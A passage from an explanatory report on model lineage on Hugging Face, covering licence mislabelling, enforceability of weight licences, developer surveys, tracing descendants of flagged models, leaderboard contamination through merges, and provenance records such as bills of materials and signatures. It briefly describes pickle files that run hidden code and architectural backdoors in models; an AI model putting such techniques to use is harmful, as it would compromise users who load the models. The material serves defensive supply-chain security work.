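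The researchers call this "permissive washing" and argue that reuse without the licence text and notices may fall outside the licence. That reading is strict, since a developer who labels its own model Apache 2.0 has made its intention fairly clear, and anyone can look up the standard text. The missing copyright notice is a harder problem, because the maker of a derivative can't pass on a notice that the parent's developer never wrote.

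The 5.75% figure is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it seems. The researchers identified applications by finding Python code that loads a model. Such code often downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, so the application's repository may not contain a copy of the model. Permissive licences attach their conditions mainly to copies, so an application that distributes none may not need to include the notice. A quantised model's repository contains a modified copy of its parent, so the duty to include the notice is much clearer there. But the audit didn't measure how often notices pass from parent to derivative.

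The same objection applies to the 35.5% in the 2025 study. Of the links that Jewitt and colleagues flagged, 84.9% connected a model with an AI-specific licence to an application with a permissive one. They counted these as conflicts because AI licences commonly require applications to include the original terms. However, an application's licence usually covers its own code, so an MIT label on the code doesn't necessarily mean that the model is under MIT too. Without this category, the share of links flagged would fall to about 5%. Two existing sets of compatibility rules, which the researchers consider unsuited to AI licences, flagged 1.1% and 3.2% of the same links.

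Wang and colleagues' 52% includes missing licences and also combinations of MIT and Apache 2.0, which many people would not call conflicts. For example, DeepReinforce released Ornith-1.0 under MIT after building it on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which both use Apache 2.0. Willison (2026) wrote in *Ornith-1.0* that the licences were compatible as far as he could tell. The Apache notices still have to stay with the weights, but the MIT label alone isn't evidence of a breach.

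Wang and colleagues also looked at links between models and their parents, the part of their study most relevant to model trees. Apache-labelled models built on Llama 2 accounted for 4.08% of the conflicts in this group. The published percentages fit a total of 49 conflicts, so this may be only two cases. The researchers reported 60 problems of various kinds to developers, who confirmed 11, denied 9 and had not replied about 40. None of the confirmed problems was between a model and its parent.

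In the July audit, Jewitt and colleagues looked for "licence laundering", in which a restriction disappears along the chain or a clear licence appears after a step that had none. Much of the second kind came from a few popular datasets. Among datasets without a declared licence, the top 10% accounted for 89.5% of the steps from such a dataset to a model with a declared licence. One was ImageNet-1K, an image collection used to train many vision models. The researchers counted the vague label "other" as no licence, so the 62.3% figure may be too high.

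Among the chains with a known licence at every stage, permissive labels survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. AI-specific labels survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence with use restrictions, but of the 321 applications that use it and have a known licence, 314 had no AI-specific label. Their developers may have had no duty to relabel their own code, but people who install one of these applications won't learn from its label that the model inside has restrictions.

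These dataset chains all come from an unusually well-documented part of the hub. The February audit found that 7.1% of models named a training dataset in August 2025 and 29.6% named a parent. Models that name neither could have better or worse licensing, and none of the audits can show which.

### Can anyone enforce the terms?

Even a clear breach may have no legal remedy. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, at least under US law, because a court could regard them as purely functional. A traditional open-source licence grants permission that copyright would otherwise withhold, and attaches conditions to that permission. If the weights have no copyright, users don't need the permission, and the conditions lose most of their force.

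A company could rely on contract law instead, since a person can agree to terms about something the other party doesn't own. But a contract binds only the people who made it, and some US courts refuse to enforce one that forbids copying that copyright law allows. Henderson and Lemley found that, by late 2024, no model developer had sued for damages or an order to stop a breach, although there were good test cases. Stable Diffusion's terms prohibit several harmful uses, and people had openly used the model to make sexual images of others without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites that offered to make such images.

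In favour of enforceability, Jewitt and colleagues cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a US case in which the court treated open-source conditions as enforceable under copyright, and a French court's substantial award in 2024 for breaches of a software licence. These cases show that a free licence can have enforceable conditions, but both concerned software code, which copyright clearly covers. They don't settle whether such a licence can control model weights.

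The Apache label's effect on the clinic depends on whether copyright protects Gemma's weights. If it does, the clinic needs Google's permission despite the label, because the start-up can't grant rights it doesn't have. The label would then mislead the clinic without freeing it from the restrictions.

If copyright doesn't protect the weights, Google has to rely on contracts. Its terms seem designed for this, since anyone who shares a derivative must include the use restrictions in an agreement with the recipient. The start-up accepted Google's terms, so Google might have a claim against it. But the start-up never passed the restrictions on, and the clinic agreed only to Apache 2.0. Under Google's terms, using the model counts as acceptance, but it would be hard to hold the clinic to terms it had never seen. In this case, the false label could remove the restrictions for everyone further down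 the tree.

The same doubt makes missing Apache and MIT texts less worrying. If nobody owns the weights, a derivative's maker doesn't need a licence to copy them, though copyright may still protect any code in the repository. Henderson and Lemley see good reason to leave many of these private terms unenforceable, because the terms can discourage research and competition. They would rather legislators decide which uses of AI to prohibit, since a legal prohibition would apply to the clinic whatever label the start-up had chosen.

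## Do developers trace lineage, and can they find the descendants of a faulty model?

Most developers don't trace a model's lineage past its parent, and the records on Hugging Face are too incomplete for anyone to find every descendant of a faulty model. A search can still find hundreds of derivatives, but learning which of them have the fault takes further testing.

### Who traces lineage

For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 producers, who had published models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who had used one in an application on GitHub. They found public email addresses for 5,981 producers and 20,787 consumers among the people behind 505,277 language models and 169,314 applications. In April and May 2026 they invited a random sample of each group, then added people who had been active in the previous six months. They report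 response rates of 7.17% for producers and 5.07% for consumers, but their invitation counts give 5.17% for consumers.

Nearly two-thirds of the producers published only one to five models a year, so the answers are weak evidence about the habits of accounts like Unsloth's, which affect thousands of pages.

Only 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of consumers traced lineage beyond the immediate parent. Some of the 50 producers and 95 consumers must not have answered, because neither percentage is possible with those totals. The percentages fit 12 of 43 producers and 22 of 70 consumers. Even if those 43 producers were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 43%, so the gap between the two groups is too small to show a real difference. The paper's abstract describes these as the shares who trace lineage, but its results section describes them as the shares who have been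 able to, which would count people who tried and failed among the rest.

Ajibode and colleagues blame the low rates on poor documentation, not lack of interest, but the answers to another of their questions cast some doubt on that. When respondents picked their top three risks in reusing a model, only 16% of producers and 6% of consumers chose hidden or undocumented upstream models. This was the consumers' least common choice, while 42% of them chose the risk that a model would perform worse than its maker claimed. Lineage is hard to trace, but many people also seem more concerned about other risks.

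In both groups, the respondents who traced lineage mainly wanted to comply with licences and other legal requirements. Consumers also wanted to know about biased data and whether the model was reliable enough for their application.

### Checks and obstacles

To verify a model's parent, 60% of producers and 40% of consumers used the hub's metadata, such as tags and model cards. This check is nearly circular, because the hub's tags repeat what the uploader declared. Papers were the next most common source (56% and 35%), followed by the organisation's reputation (48% and 24%). Only 24% of producers and 15% of consumers audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. About 14% of each group used lineage tools, which they found unreliable.

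Respondents could choose several obstacles to tracing:

| Obstacle | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and papers | 54% | 42% |
| Creators did not document the base model | 40% | 45% |
| Several overlapping adaptations, hard to separate | 36% | 24% |
| Derivatives not clearly linked to their parents | 36% | 22% |
| No standard format for lineage | 34% | 27% |
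| Inconsistent model names | 26% | 23% |

Only 22% of producers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. The most common reason was lack of time, with 64% saying that deadlines always or often got in the way. Some also cited the difficulty of capturing all the technical details (38%) or the lack of a clear standard (28%). Only 10% always or often withheld details because the base model was proprietary. If that is typical, most missing parents are omitted because of haste rather than secrecy, though people who hide a parent are probably less likely to answer surveys about it.

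Producers and consumers also gave significantly different answers about where to put 16 of 20 kinds of information. Some of this disagreement may be only in terminology, because on Hugging Face the README is the model card. For example, 65% of producers put test results in the README, while consumers most often looked for them in the model card. The disagreement over training settings seems more real, since two-thirds of producers put these in the README as well, whereas 42% of consumers expected a separate configuration file.

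### What each group wants

The three improvements producers most wanted were standard model names, mandatory version numbers that show how much has changed, and a visual lineage graph. Consumers preferred a mandatory model card template, mandatory disclosure of parent models and other dependencies, and standard names. The consumers' first two choices would give producers more work. But the lineage graph that producers want depends on the disclosure that consumers want, because a hub can't show links that nobody has declared.

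The researchers also asked which measures would meet the most resistance. A compulsory standard format for AI bills of materials came first, named by 60% of producers and 35% of consumers. A rule that all versions of a model must share one repository came second (42% and 26%). Respondents said it would disrupt existing work and ignore differences in purpose and licence between versions. Tools that generate bills of materials came third (32% and 20%). One producer compared tracking every data source to counting grains of sand on a beach, and a consumer expected the tools to invent or omit details. Respondents were predicting how other people would react, so these answers don't show that 60% of producers would refuse to use a standard format.

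### Searching downwards from a faulty root

When respondents suspected a flaw in a model they had built on, they relied more on testing their own model or application than on checking its dependencies. Testing is sensible for someone with one product to check, but it doesn't help the developer of the faulty model, who needs to know whom to warn.

Suppose the developer of a root model, R, discovers that someone tampered with its training data. The developer first has to establish which commits of R are affected. A search for models whose base_model tag names R then lists its direct derivatives, and the same search for each derivative lists the next generation. The developer repeats this until no new names appear, skipping models already listed, because a merge can turn up on two branches.

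If a model's parent entry is missing, the search misses that model and every model it could have reached only through it. Suppose 70% of makers name the true parent, the rest name nobody, and the gaps are independent. The search then finds 70% of the first generation, 49% of the second and 34% of the third. An entry that skips a generation and names R does no harm here, because the search starts from R and not from a fine-tune.

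The developer can't find adapters by looking for copies of R's weights, because adapter files contain none. Even if an adapter's page lists its parent, a user can load the adapter with another copy of R, and that combination has no page. A merge looks unrelated to R if its list of parents leaves out the one that descends from R.

The largest gap in tracing descendants is models that are never uploaded to the hub. A company that downloads R, fine-tunes it and runs it on its own servers creates no base_model entry, and download counts don't identify the company. A developer that makes people request access, as Meta did for Llama 2, may have a list of contacts, but that list won't include anyone who downloaded a quantised copy from another account. Comparing weights can suggest a public model's parent when its entry is missing, but developers can't do this for private copies because they don't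 have the weights.

### Where 16,977 flagged models went

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, ran a search like this on 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Some of the flagged files could run hidden code on the computer that loads them, which is possible with pickle, a Python file format that can store instructions as well as numbers. Other models had a backdoor in their architecture or unsafe operations that run when the model does.

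The researchers looked for the models' names in public code and applications, and used base_model tags to find fine-tunes:

| Where they looked | Flagged models with a match | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tunes on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 fine-tunes |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

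A match in this table is only a possible exposure, because the packages come from repositories that mention a flagged model and may not contain the model itself. The most mentioned model was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. In a smaller sample, however, Nguyen and colleagues identified 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its flaw, and in 553 of them the safeguard was absent, omitted or switched off.

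The figure of 419 is probably an undercount, and Nguyen and colleagues call their exposure figures a likely lower bound. They could follow only declared links, and they counted children but not later generations. They may also have missed other kinds of derivative. They report that 57 flagged models had a flagged parent, but that only 43 of the 419 fine-tunes were flagged. These two numbers should match if they cover the same links, so the 57 may include adapters, quantised models or merges that the 419 leaves out. Four models accounted for 206 of the 419 fine-tunes, so a single popular model with undeclared children could change the total a lot.

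### Descent doesn't prove inheritance

About one in ten of the 419 fine-tunes had a flag of its own. The rest are not necessarily safe, because the scanner may not have checked them, but having a flagged parent doesn't prove they are dangerous.

The researchers' main example is a flagged sentiment classifier by lxyuan, with over 655,000 downloads and 24 recorded fine-tunes. Only four had moved to safetensors, a format that can't carry hidden code. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, though several triggered warnings about their pickle files. The researchers conclude that the vulnerability may have spread.

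A model file in a risky format does not necessarily contain malicious code. Fine-tuning software normally loads the numbers from the parent's file, changes them and writes a new file. Code hidden in the parent's file could run on the maker's computer during loading, but the software would not ordinarily copy it into the new file. A fine-tune saved as a pickle file could therefore be harmless even if its parent contained malicious code. The maker could also add malicious code to a fine-tune of a clean parent.

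Other faults are inherited differently. A backdoor built into the architecture passes to any derivative that keeps that part of the architecture. A bias in the weights may persist, fade or grow during fine-tuning, depending on the new data. Most faults in the weights will probably survive quantisation. Merging models may dilute a fault from one parent. A search for descendants produces a list of models to check with a test suited to the fault.

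### Contamination on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2023 and 2024, a well-documented case of a fault spreading through merges occurred on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their scores on public tests. Some developers had trained models on data that included test questions, a fault known as contamination. It was mostly accidental, and it raised the models' scores above what their abilities justified.

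In the thread *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, natolambert gave an early warning that UltraFeedback, a fine-tuning dataset, contained questions from TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's tests. A Hugging Face employee asked for a list of the affected models, ideally with a source for each, and later closed the thread because nobody had replied.

Users eventually made such a list by hand in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. Nectar was a second dataset with the same problem. One user found ten suspect models in the leaderboard's top 20, some trained on the datasets and others descended from models that were. The user had to rely on memory for two of the ten because their pages were gone. Two others, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct and its fine-tune meow, were wrongly suspected, because SOLAR's makers had used a cleaned version of UltraFeedback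 without the TruthfulQA questions.

Hugging Face staff tested suspected models from the list with an unfinished tool, confirmed contamination, and hid flagged models from the default view. They couldn't test the whole leaderboard because the tool needed data they hadn't saved from earlier evaluations. Habib's edit, *flag model*, shows that the flags were a list of model names in the leaderboard's code, each with a link to a discussion. A flag on a parent model therefore didn't affect its derivatives until someone reported them too.

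Merging outpaced that effort because makers chose the highest-scoring models as parents, and many of those were contaminated. The merges scored higher still and became parents in turn. In MichaelKarpe's report, *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, every 7-billion-weight model above a certain point in the ranking appeared to be contaminated, several through merges with the same two models.

A parent model could also disappear from the hub while its descendants remained. According to rishiraj, in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, many people had used the suspect model Marcoroni-7B-v3 in merges before it disappeared. Staff didn't usually flag deleted models, so the merges stayed on the leaderboard even though nobody could examine their parent. Another user pointed out that the case against Marcoroni was still only a suspicion. One prominent maker, mlabonne,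 nevertheless asked staff to flag all the models concerned, including mlabonne's own, and began building new merges from other parents.

### Seven steps to a dataset

The discussion *[FLAG] CultriX/MistralTrix-v1* shows how much work one lineage could take. A volunteer, kno10, first accused MistralTrix of using a contaminated dataset, which turned out to be wrong. kno10 then looked at its ancestors and proposed this chain:

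1. MistralTrix-v1 is a fine-tune of GML-Mistral-merged.
2. GML-Mistral-merged is a merge that includes a "quantum" model.
3. The quantum model comes from go-bruins-v2.1.1.
4. go-bruins-v2.1.1 comes from trinity-v1.
5. trinity-v1 is a merge that includes LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO.
6. LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO was a fine-tune on Nectar.
7. Nectar contains TruthfulQA questions.

The evidence for the third step was in a screenshot, so a text search couldn't find it. The chain also seems to have a gap. The merge's card named quantum-v0.01, but the screenshot was about quantum-dpo-v0.1, and nobody in the discussion established that these were the same model.

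MistralTrix's maker, CultriX, asked how anyone knew that the parents were contaminated. Both had flags, but the linked discussion no longer gave the reason. A staff member thought that someone had linked the wrong page or edited a comment, and considered starting a spreadsheet of flags. CultriX accepted that a contaminated model deserved a flag but objected to treating a model as contaminated because of its parents. Staff replied that they had not flagged MistralTrix, and that it was missing from the default view only because they were hiding all merges.

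### What the platform changed

Hiding merges was the broadest measure. Staff said they did this because people were flooding the leaderboard and most visitors didn't want models whose data and licences were so hard to trace. The filter relied on makers to tag their models as merges, even if the merging had happened several generations earlier. In adamo1139's thread, *Flagging models with incorrect tags*, a volunteer and a staff member looked for untagged merges. They also flagged models that were not merges, such as SUS-Chat-34B, and there was then no easy way to remove a flag.

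The measure also gave model makers a reason to disclose less. adamo1139 reported that some uploaders of suspected merges had stopped publishing any real details of how they made their models. Staff had already begun to require a licence tag and a model card of a minimum length, but had found no good way to make uploaders declare parent models or training data. fblgit later complained in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that people were still submitting merges under the wrong label. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, which evaluated more than 11,000 models.

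An outside study suggests the clean-up was incomplete. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) compared models' scores on well-known tests with their scores on new questions of the same kind, using other models to correct for differences in difficulty. The three top-ranked 7-billion-parameter models in May 2024 all scored about 7 points too high on GSM8K, a test of school maths.

This doesn't prove that they inherited contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection could be the cause instead, since makers often tried many merges and kept the one with the best score. If 100 merges all have a true score of 70% on a test with 1,000 questions and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 73.6% by chance. The effect would usually be smaller for real merges, because they share parents and make similar mistakes.

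The root model may have been contaminated too. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored about 8 points too high on GSM8K. One leaderboard user had tested trinity-v1 for contamination by comparing it with Mistral-7B-v0.1. That comparison could miss any contamination the two models shared.

### How software packages differ

Developers of ordinary software can search for affected descendants much more easily. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) mapped 13,486 packages for building language model software on PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript, and traced 180 known vulnerabilities through the packages' 28,704 declared dependencies. On average, a critical vulnerability reached 142 packages at the second layer of the dependency trees and 238 at the third. A fault in Hugging Face's Transformers library could affect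 more than 1,300 packages.

Package registries have better records than model hubs mainly because software depends on them. A package that relies on another usually has to name it, or the installer won't fetch it and the program will fail, but a fine-tune runs even if its base_model field is empty. Package dependencies can also go unrecorded when a developer copies someone else's code instead of declaring a dependency, but fine-tunes are normally made by copying.

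Nguyen and colleagues point to software tools such as npm audit, pip-audit and GitHub's Dependabot, which compare a project's dependencies with published vulnerabilities and alert its developers. The researchers found no mature equivalent for models, and Protect AI's flags don't reach the code that loads a flagged model. A software alert doesn't prove harm, since a program may never use the faulty part of a package, but it reaches a developer who can check whether it does.

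Fixing a faulty model also differs from fixing a faulty software package. When a package's maintainer fixes a fault, other projects can often install the new version without changing their own code. A fine-tune contains its own altered copy of the parent's weights, so correcting the parent doesn't change it. Its maker has to repeat the training, which requires the original data and enough interest. An adapter loads its parent separately, much as a project loads a package, but its maker trained it to work with the old weights and would need to test it with the new ones.

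## What lineage records have been proposed, and do they work?

Standards bodies, companies and researchers have proposed records that list what went into a model, show who published its files or document its training. These records make a publisher's claims easier to find and harder to alter. Most can't establish that a fine-tune came from the parent model its maker named, because that requires a trustworthy record of the training run or a comparison of the weights.

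### Inventories of a model's ingredients

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) likens a bill of materials to the ingredients list on a food packet and a model card to the nutrition label. Two established formats for bills of materials are CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both were first used to inventory ordinary software and later gained fields for models and datasets.

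CycloneDX identifies each model by a package URL, which gives the hub, the owner and the model's name. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends adding the commit, which a base_model entry can't include. The identifier can also point to a single file. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-GGUF repository, for instance, holds four copies quantised to different precisions, and an inventory can specify which one a product uses.

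The format lists a model's parents as ancestors in a field called "pedigree". Each ancestor can have its own inventory, so a reader could follow a lineage from one record to the next. But the guide's example for Unsloth's build of Llama 3.2 3B names Meta's model as the ancestor without a commit or file hash to identify the version Unsloth used. The format also has a field for descendants, but an inventory's author can list only those known at the time.

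The current standard, Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), covers CycloneDX 1.7. OWASP CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. More than 300 tools use CycloneDX, but that number covers the whole format and doesn't show how many people use it for models.

Version 2.0 will record each claim's author, method, evidence and level of confidence, and one document can hold conflicting claims. This would suit lineage well because an uploader could declare Gemma as the parent, and a researcher who had compared the weights could add that another model was the more likely parent. The hub currently has no field for the researcher's finding.

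SPDX describes a supply chain as a graph of items connected by typed relationships. One type can link a model to its training data, and another can link a descendant to its ancestor. SPDX 3.0.1 defines nine profiles but requires only the Core profile, so a valid record can omit the AI and Dataset profiles.

SPDX's *Dataset* specification requires anyone who uses that profile to give two licences for each dataset. The declared licence is the one the supplier names, and the concluded licence is the one the record's author believes applies. Separating the two would help with mislabelled licences, but SPDX allows "no assertion" for an answer, so a valid record may lack this information.

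ISO (2026) has a draft international standard based on SPDX 3.0. In January, SPDX (2026) released a candidate for version 3.1, for testing only. The candidate updates the AI and Dataset profiles and increases the relationship types from 59 to 76 (Bennet, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, 2026).

### Generators and templates

Few uploaders are likely to write an inventory by hand, so some programs build one from information already on the hub. One is the OWASP generator whose inventories averaged 54 out of 100 in the study by Erfan and colleagues. An earlier tool, ALOHA, converts card metadata into CycloneDX format. Its developers tried it on 312 models and found that incomplete metadata and the lack of a standard card limited the results.

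These generators can't supply a parent model that nobody has named, and if someone has named the wrong parent, they would copy the error into the inventory, where it might look more official. Erfan and colleagues checked that every inventory was valid, but only in the sense that a program could read the file and find the expected fields.

Generated inventories are still useful to a company that runs hundreds of models, because it can search all the inventories for one ancestor. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes GUAC, a tool that combines many inventories into a graph. When someone reports a vulnerability, users can query the graph to find what the vulnerability affects.

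Better templates would give the generators more to work with, though they can't help the models that have no card, which are about a third of the total. The draft documentation standard that NIST's consortium published in September 2025 includes a template for datasets and another for models. It is a "zero draft", an early text for a standards body, in this case ISO, to develop. Bajcsy and Keyrouz argue that AI practice changes faster than this process, and suggest regularly comparing the templates with the cards that people publish.

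### Signatures

A signature can show who published a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the signing program computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. It then lists every file's path and hash in a manifest, which the publisher signs with a private key. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and use the matching public key to check the signature.

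Engineers from Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA described a common format for signing models in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signing software works with models of any size and format. Publishers can sign with their own keys or use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an existing online account.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the signing format, has worked with Google to integrate it into Kaggle. In March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) published a guide to signing models, with maturity levels for organisations adopting signing.

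A model's signature doesn't cover its derivatives, because fine-tuning or quantising the model produces new files with new hashes. Whoever quantises a model signed by NVIDIA has to sign the new files themselves, and users have to decide whether they trust that person.

Signatures would help with abandoned account names. A stranger who took over the name DentalAI could upload a model under it but couldn't sign the model with DentalAI's old key. A program would reject the upload if it required that particular key, but not if it accepted any valid signature.

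The value of a signature also depends on who signs. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, points out that when a software registry signs uploads itself, a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a bug in Sigstore, a signing service, that could turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

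Even a valid signature doesn't establish where the weights came from. A company could copy a competitor's model, deny it and sign the files with its own key, and every signature check would pass.

Signatures and inventories can be more useful together. Mikhalev's *AI-BOM at Admission* (2026) demonstrates a server cluster that reads a model's inventory before running it. The cluster blocked a model with a valid signature because of its licence. But this check only works if the licence entry is correct. If a company banned models under Gemma's terms, a Gemma fine-tune labelled Apache 2.0 would still get through.

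### Records of the training run

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file. For ordinary software, it often lists the source code, its commit and the process that built the program. For a fine-tune, it could include the hashes of the parent, the training data, the training program and the finished weights. If the system that ran the training signs this statement, readers don't have to rely only on the maker's word about the parent.

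Erfan and colleagues describe several systems of this kind. AIBoMGen produces a signed inventory during training that lists the datasets, the software environment and hashes. Atlas (unrelated to Horwitz and colleagues' method of the same name for recovering lineage) records the stages of a machine-learning pipeline, using protected areas of a processor and public logs that reveal later changes. Laminator and AICert also use hardware to support claims about a model's properties or training.

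Hardware matters because whoever controls an ordinary computer can alter the training program and make it sign anything. A processor with a protected area computes a hash of the program it loads there and signs that hash with a key built into the chip. A verifier can then check that the chip is genuine and ran the expected program. The program can hash its inputs and outputs in this protected area, which the computer's owner can't easily tamper with.

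The verifier still has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the training program. An attestation also can't show that the data was lawful or harmless. If a dataset contained test questions or a backdoor, an attestation that a model was trained on it would still be accurate.

These systems would be hardest to introduce among hobbyists, who often train on home computers or cheap rented machines without suitable hardware. The systems also can't attest to training that has already happened, so the millions of existing derivatives would still lack such records.

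OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a hardware scheme with a different purpose, restricts a model's weights to approved hardware. This is more useful to a company guarding private weights than to a hub that lets anyone download them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the scheme's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

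### Records of the training data

Apache Sourcelume covers training data, which the hub's model tree omits. It provides a format for signed records and a registry for looking them up. It became a top-level Apache project in August 2026, according to *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (Apache Software Foundation, 2026).

*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes two kinds of record. The first gives a dataset's origin, licence and chain of custody. The second lists the datasets used to train a model, with the number of tokens from each and its share of the total. The model's producer marks the list "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed", so a reader can tell a deliberate refusal from an empty field.

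Sourcelume doesn't certify that the claims in its records are true. Goodyear, who chairs the project, said in MyChesCo's *Apache Projects Advance as AI, Streaming Demands Grow* that "anyone downstream can verify who said it and that it hasn't changed". This is useful because researchers can't easily compare or correct claims scattered across papers and cards. There is little evidence of use so far. Nierbeck and Goodyear describe a trial on one public collection of training text, the DFM Mímir corpus, and a demonstration with a very small model.

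The word "complete" could be ambiguous for a derivative model. The maker of a Gemma fine-tune can list every medical question used in the fine-tuning, but not the data Google used to train the parent model. Readers would need to know whether "complete" covers only the latest training step or the whole lineage.

### One fine-tune, entry by entry

Suppose that the start-up with the medical fine-tune of Gemma 3 12B wants to document it properly. A shortened CycloneDX entry might look like this, if each model had a single weight file:

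```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "startup/medical-12b",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/startup/medical-12b@9f2c...",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b41e..."}],
  "licenses": [{"license": {"name": "Gemma Terms of Use"}}],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "google/gemma-3-12b-it",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/google/gemma-3-12b-it@77ac...",
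      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "05d8..."}]
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{"type": "dataset", "name": "medical-questions-v2"}]
    }
  }
}
```

The start-up adds a hash of the dataset and an attestation for the training step, then signs everything. The clinic that wants to use the model could check some of this itself:

| Entry | What the clinic can check | What it has to take on trust |
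|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune's hash | The download matches the record | That the record is genuine |
| Signature | The start-up's key signed the record | That nobody has stolen the key |
| Parent's name and hash | Google published this exact file | That the start-up built on it |
| Dataset's hash | A public dataset matches the record | That the start-up used this data and no other |
| Training step | The attestation links these inputs to the fine-tune | Whoever ran and signed the training |
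| Licence | Google's terms match the entry | That the start-up has met those terms |

The parent's hash is the easiest entry to misread. It identifies the exact file the start-up means, even if Google later changes the repository or somebody else takes over the name, but it doesn't prove that the start-up used that file. Anyone can download Gemma, compute its hash and put the result in the record of an unrelated model.

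A verifier can sometimes rebuild an ordinary program from its source code and get an identical file, but this rarely works for a fine-tuned model. The verifier would need the data, the exact settings and enough computing power. Even with all of these, small differences in how processors add numbers can produce slightly different weights.

If the start-up signs its own attestation, the clinic also has only the start-up's word for the training step. A signature from an independent training service would be better evidence. Without one, the clinic could compare the fine-tune's weights with Gemma's. A close match would show that the two are related, but the start-up might have begun with someone else's fine-tune of Gemma and left that model out of the record.

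The hobbyist's quantised copy of the fine-tune is much easier to verify, because making it involves no training. Someone with the same software, settings and parent file can repeat the rounding and should get the same weights. For formats such as GPTQ, they also need the sample text the maker used to choose the rounding. They can check simple merges the same way if the maker publishes the full recipe and all the parents are available. For both kinds of derivative, a detailed record would let a stranger confirm the parents without trusting the uploader.

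### Empty, false and missing records

The proposals handle the three most common failures very differently:

| Record or check | Publisher leaves the parent out | Publisher names a false parent | Parent has no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Can expose the gap | Repeats the error | Can still identify the parent's file |
| Generator | May find a name elsewhere on the card | Repeats the error | Can't fill in the history |
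| Signature | No help | Links the error to a signer | No help |
| Independent training attestation | Records the parent automatically | Can show which file the training used | History starts at the parent's file |
| Weight comparison | Can suggest a parent | Can reveal an unlikely match | May find older relatives |

People reading an inventory will notice a missing parent only if they look for that field, and the format needs an explicit way to distinguish a model with no parent from one whose parent is unknown.

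The hardest of these problems is a parent with no record, because the derivative's maker usually can't fix it. Sheh and Geappen point out that food recalls work because each manufacturer has to track its suppliers and the batch numbers of its ingredients. On a model hub, one maker who keeps no records can leave a gap in the history of every later derivative. The next maker can still record the hash of the parent's file and mark its history as unknown. If someone later works out where that file came from, the hash will link the new information to every derivative whose record includes it.

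### Who should do the work?

Hugging Face could require every uploader to answer a question about the model's parent. Between December 2025 and late October 2026, the hub gained about 2,900 models a day. If naming a parent takes a minute, the requirement would take about 48 hours of uploaders' time a day, spread over thousands of people. Liang and colleagues needed 40 minutes for each detailed card they wrote, and at that rate 2,900 cards would take more than 1,900 hours a day. Much of this time would come from volunteers, and respondents to Ajibode and colleagues' survey expected a compulsory bill of materials to meet more resistance than any other measure.

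A short required field therefore seems reasonable, as long as it accepts "trained from scratch", "unknown" and "not on this hub". Without those options, some uploaders would have no correct answer to give and would have to invent one. Uploaders could still lie, and they would have more reason to if the answer affected their ranking. After the Open LLM Leaderboard hid merges, some makers reportedly stopped explaining how they had made their models.

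Recording lineage automatically would require even less work from volunteers. Hugging Face's download software already stores each model in a folder named after its commit, so a training program could copy the parent's name and commit into the card. PEFT and mergekit already fill in parent names this way. Most of the remaining work is for the developers of those tools, who would have to handle local folders, private parents and renamed models.

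Automatic capture is well suited to cases where a maker leaves out the parent model in haste. It is much weaker against deception, because the maker can edit the card before uploading it.

The platform is in the best position to catch false entries. Without opening the weights, it could reject an entry that names a parent that doesn't exist, creates a loop in the lineage, or cites a commit that isn't in the parent's history. It could also warn the uploader when the licence differs from the parent's, which would catch honest mistakes before anyone copied them.

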